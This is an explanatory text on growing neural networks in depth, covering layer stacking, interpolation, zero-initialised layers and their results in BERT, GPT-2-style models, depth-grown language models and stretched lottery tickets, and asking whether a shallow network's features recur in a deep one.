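There are several ways to turn three trained layers into six. Stacking repeats the whole sequence (1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3), while interpolation puts each copy next to its source (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024) describes variants that repeat only the top few layers. The new layers can instead start with random weights, or with weights that make them add nothing to the residual stream, which keeps the network's predictions the same until training resumes.

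The choice can affect the solution that training reaches. Suppose the one-number network has to multiply its input by 1.8, and its single trained layer has a₁ = 0.8. The first three rows of the table show what happens if we add a second layer and continue training in small steps. In the last row, both layers train together from the start.

| Second layer | a₁ and a₂ at first | Output for an input of 1 | a₁ and a₂ after training |
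|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the first | 0.8 and 0.8 | 3.24 | 0.34 and 0.34 |
| Small random value | 0.8 and 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.76 and 0.03 |
| Zero | 0.8 and 0 | 1.80 | 0.8 and 0 |
| Trained from the start | 0 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 and 0.34 |

All four networks end up computing the same function. The copied layer overshoots at first, and training then weakens both layers until they match the network trained at full depth. With a zero layer, the network makes no errors, so training leaves the shallow solution unchanged.

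On a harder task, the shallow network still makes errors that a new layer could learn to correct, but not if all the layer's weights start at zero. If the layer computes v × w × x, the gradient for v is proportional to w and the gradient for w is proportional to v, so if both start at zero, neither can change. Setting only v to zero avoids this problem. In *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*, Bu (2025) found that copied layers with only their last linear step set to zero trained as fast as exact copies, without the temporary jump in loss that exact copies cause.

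### Stacking BERT

Gong, He and colleagues grew BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, in *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking* (2019). They had noticed that most of its attention heads attend to neighbouring tokens, to a special token at the start of the text, or to both. Heads near the top of the network looked much like heads near the bottom, and heads in a shallow BERT looked like those in a deep one. These similarities, which they judged by eye from sample sentences, suggested that trained layers might be useful at other depths.

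They trained a 3-layer model for 50,000 steps, doubled its depth and trained the 6-layer model for 70,000 steps, then doubled the depth again and trained the 12-layer model for 280,000 steps. The final model had about the same validation loss as one trained at full depth for 400,000 steps, but training took 338 hours instead of 441. It also scored slightly higher on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks (78.4 against 77.4).

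Right after the second doubling, heads in the top six layers attended much like the heads they were copied from. After another 70,000 steps, some had regained functions they lost when copied, while others had developed new patterns. When Gong and colleagues instead added layers that initially did nothing, with random weights except for a last step set to zero, the new heads failed to learn such patterns and the loss stayed higher. Stacking also stopped saving time if they trained the shallow model for too long first.

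In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) argued that many claims of faster training rest on unfair comparisons. Models usually perform best only after the learning rate has decayed, so an ordinary model stopped partway looks worse than it should. They gave each method the same computing time and let the learning rate decay fully within it. On a test of following instructions, a stacked version of the language model T5 scored 38.9 after six hours, and an ordinarily trained one scored 34.2. After 24 hours, the stacked model scored 38.9 and the ordinary one 39.5. Stacking gave a lower training loss at every time limit, but the gap had almost closed by 24 hours.

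We expect the advantage to fade if the full-depth model eventually learns the features that the shallow one supplied, or if it reaches the same performance with different features. The savings can still matter for large models trained on a limited budget. *InfiX-V1* (2026) reports that a single round of stacking let mixture-of-experts models reach the same loss with about 20 per cent less computation.

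### Starting with one layer or none

Bu took the idea to its limit by starting with a language model of one layer, or none, and expanding it to full depth in a single step. The largest target was a GPT-2-style model with 60 layers and 7 billion parameters. The zero-layer version had 0.15 billion, about 2 per cent as many. The cost of a training step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so expanding the model after 80 per cent of the steps costs

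0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.22

of what training at full size would, a saving of nearly 80 per cent. The final validation loss was within 0.2 per cent of the full-size model's. For a 12-layer target with 124 million parameters, the difference was less than 0.5 per cent.

The loss jumps when the model is expanded. To test whether the earlier training still helped, Bu trained a full-size model from scratch for only as many steps as the grown model spends at full size, with its own complete learning-rate schedule. The model trained from scratch had a clearly higher loss, so the grown model had benefited from its earlier training.

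A deep network grown from a zero-layer one can inherit only the embedding, the unembedding and the final normalisation, since every layer is new and starts with random weights. Chang and Bergen's experiments with random layers showed how much bigram information trained embeddings contain. Bu's result suggests that this information is useful to a 60-layer model, but it gives no evidence about whether attention heads or MLP features recur.

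A deeper starting point didn't help much either. Expanding a six-layer model about 60 per cent of the way through training worked about as well as expanding a one-layer model at that point, though the six-layer model took more compute to train. If the trained layers already contained features that the deep model would otherwise have learned slowly, we might expect the model expanded from six layers to catch up sooner. But models with similar losses could still differ in what they learned.

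New random layers worked best when Bu placed them after the trained ones. Placing them before the trained layers caused a much larger jump in loss, presumably because the trained layers then received inputs unlike those they were trained on. This fits the view that a shallow network's layers belong near the start of a deep one, but the same result would occur with any layers trained to take embeddings directly as input.

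Apart from all-zero layers, the main cause of failure was the timing of the expansion. When the learning rate stayed constant until near the end of training, a grown 12-layer model needed about 30,000 steps, or 16 billion tokens, to catch up with one trained at full depth, whether it was expanded 10 or 60 per cent of the way through. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually throughout training, models expanded at the halfway point or later didn't catch up.

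### Models grown four layers at a time

These studies mostly test whether a grown model performs as well as an ordinary one. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) also examined how grown models compute. They trained language models of two sizes, one with 360 million parameters and 32 layers and the other with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. They started each grown model with four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle until it reached full depth. Each new layer began with a copy of an existing layer's weights and of the optimizer's running averages of that layer's past gradients, and the two layers could then diverge during training.

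They compared two ways of choosing the layers to copy. An existing method, MIDAS, divides the network into blocks of four and copies the middle block. Their own method, LIDAS, copies the four layers at the exact middle, even if they straddle two blocks. An eight-layer network would grow as follows:

- MIDAS: 1, 2, 3, 4, **1, 2, 3, 4**, 5, 6, 7, 8
- LIDAS: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, **3, 4, 5, 6**, 7, 8

Stages became longer as the network grew. For the 24-layer model, the four-layer stage lasted about 8,000 of the 200,000 steps, and the full-depth stage lasted nearly 80,000. Growing the network took about 77 per cent as much computation as ordinary training. The table gives results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, where lower loss is better.

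| Measure | Full depth throughout | MIDAS | LIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.96 | 1.97 | 1.96 |
| Factual questions without supporting text | 18.6 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| Mathematics word problems | 13.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| Reasoning primitives | 34.8 | 40.9 | 47.3 |

Reasoning primitives are simple synthetic tasks, such as continuing a repeated list of words or finding the value of c given "a=3, b=8, c=a". The gains on these tasks were less consistent in the smaller model, where the baseline scored 30.1, MIDAS 28.2 and LIDAS 31.2.

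The grown models had almost the same loss as the baseline but used their layers differently. Kapl and colleagues fitted a small map from each layer's activations to a prediction and measured the predictions' accuracy on a variable-assignment task. The baseline was close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more than the baseline. Unlike the grown models, the baseline resembled the models of Csordás and colleagues, in which the second half of the layers mostly refines the current prediction.

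The middle layers of a grown network also follow a repeating pattern. Within each block of four layers, attention contributes least to the residual stream in the first layer and most in the last. In the MIDAS model, the third layer of each middle block draws directly on the output of almost every earlier layer. The MLP weights remain similar across blocks after training, whereas in the baseline their similarity is close to zero.

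Because the blocks do similar work, swapping two of them in the middle of a grown model causes relatively little damage, much less than the same swap causes in the baseline. Reversing four consecutive layers harms a grown model more than swapping whole blocks does, especially when the four layers span two blocks, so the order of layers within a block matters more than the order of the blocks.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found the same patterns in looped models, which apply one set of layers several times. They then ran a four-layer block from the middle of a grown model more than once when answering questions. This as much as doubled accuracy on one copying task, even though the model had never trained with repeated layers. The baseline, trained at full depth, rarely benefited, so the grown models seem to have learned a step worth repeating that the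 baseline did not learn.

Induction heads show the same repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* traced heads in a grown 36-layer model to four ancestors. Ten of the twelve strongest heads came from two of these ancestors, both of which already performed induction before the first growth step. The strong heads recur at the same position within their layers, in layers separated by multiples of four. An ordinary 36-layer model trained on the same data did not show this pattern. Removing the top-ranked induction heads also harmed predictions late in a text more in the grown model than in the ordinary one, so the grown model relied on them more.

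### Stretching a sparse subnetwork

Researchers have also tried to transfer part of a shallow network. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can learn the task about as well when trained alone. The usual way to find one is to train the network, delete the smallest weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and repeat. This takes a lot of compute, so in *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), Chen, Cheng and colleagues asked whether a ticket found in one residual network could be adapted to a deeper or shallower one.

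To stretch a ticket, they copy residual blocks along with the record of which weights to delete. For example, each stage of ResNet-20 has three blocks, B₀, B₁ and B₂. The corresponding stage of ResNet-32 has five, which they fill with either B₀, B₁, B₂, B₁, B₂ or B₀, B₁, B₁, B₂, B₂. They never duplicate the first block of a stage because it changes the size of the image representation. To squeeze a ticket into a shallower network, they drop blocks.

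On ImageNet, with about 74 per cent of the weights deleted, a ticket found directly in ResNet-34 reached 74.2 per cent accuracy. One stretched from ResNet-26 reached 73.4 per cent, and one from ResNet-18 reached 71.9 per cent. Among the pruning methods that choose weights without repeated training, the best reached 69.7 per cent. On CIFAR-10, randomising either the ticket's starting weights or the choice of deleted weights reduced accuracy when few weights remained.

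Stretching worked less well over larger differences in depth. A ticket stretched from ResNet-14 to ResNet-20 was nearly as good as one found directly in ResNet-20, but when stretched to ResNet-44 or deeper networks, it did no better than the methods that need less computation. Chen and colleagues suggest that each duplication adds some error, and that the total becomes too large after many duplications.

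The results are only indirect evidence about features. A ticket contains weights from early in training, and the stretched network then trains in full. Only a good starting point and a pattern of connections transfer, so the finished networks could still contain different features.

### From growth to recurrence

Successful growth shows that a deep network can at least start from what a shallow one has learned, but not that it would have learned the same features from scratch. Bu's theoretical analysis assumes a strong form of recurrence, in which the best parameters for the large model are the best parameters for the small one plus some extra ones. Backward feature correction is a reason to doubt this assumption, but growth can still work because the old layers keep training, unlike the frozen ones in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

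Copied layers might also help even if a deep network trained from scratch would not learn the same features. *Stacking as Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2024) compares stacking to a standard way of speeding up optimisation, in which each update partly repeats the previous one. On this account, a copied layer helps because it continues a change that was already reducing the error.

Growth experiments also provide little support for the stretching hypothesis. If a deep network performs a shallow one's steps in the same order but more gradually, interpolation should give it a better start than stacking, which runs the whole sequence twice. Bu found almost no difference between the two, and Chen and colleagues found the same for tickets. Bu also cites two studies that disagree about which is better.

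Failed growth is equally hard to interpret. An all-zero layer fails because it receives no gradient, and late expansion fails because the learning rate is already too low. In both cases, the shallow network's features might still have suited the deep network.

A better test would compare the shallow network with both a grown network and several networks trained at full depth. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* made a similar comparison of behaviour rather than features, using images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and a new image to label. During training, a model could find the label by finding a matching character among the eight, or by memorising which label goes with which character. The researchers tested each ability separately in a 4-layer model, a 12-layer model trained at full depth, and a model grown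 from 4 layers to 12. The grown model scored about the same as the 4-layer model on both tests, while the full-depth model was better at recalling memorised labels and worse at using the examples. So on this task, the shallow network's behaviour recurred only in the grown network.
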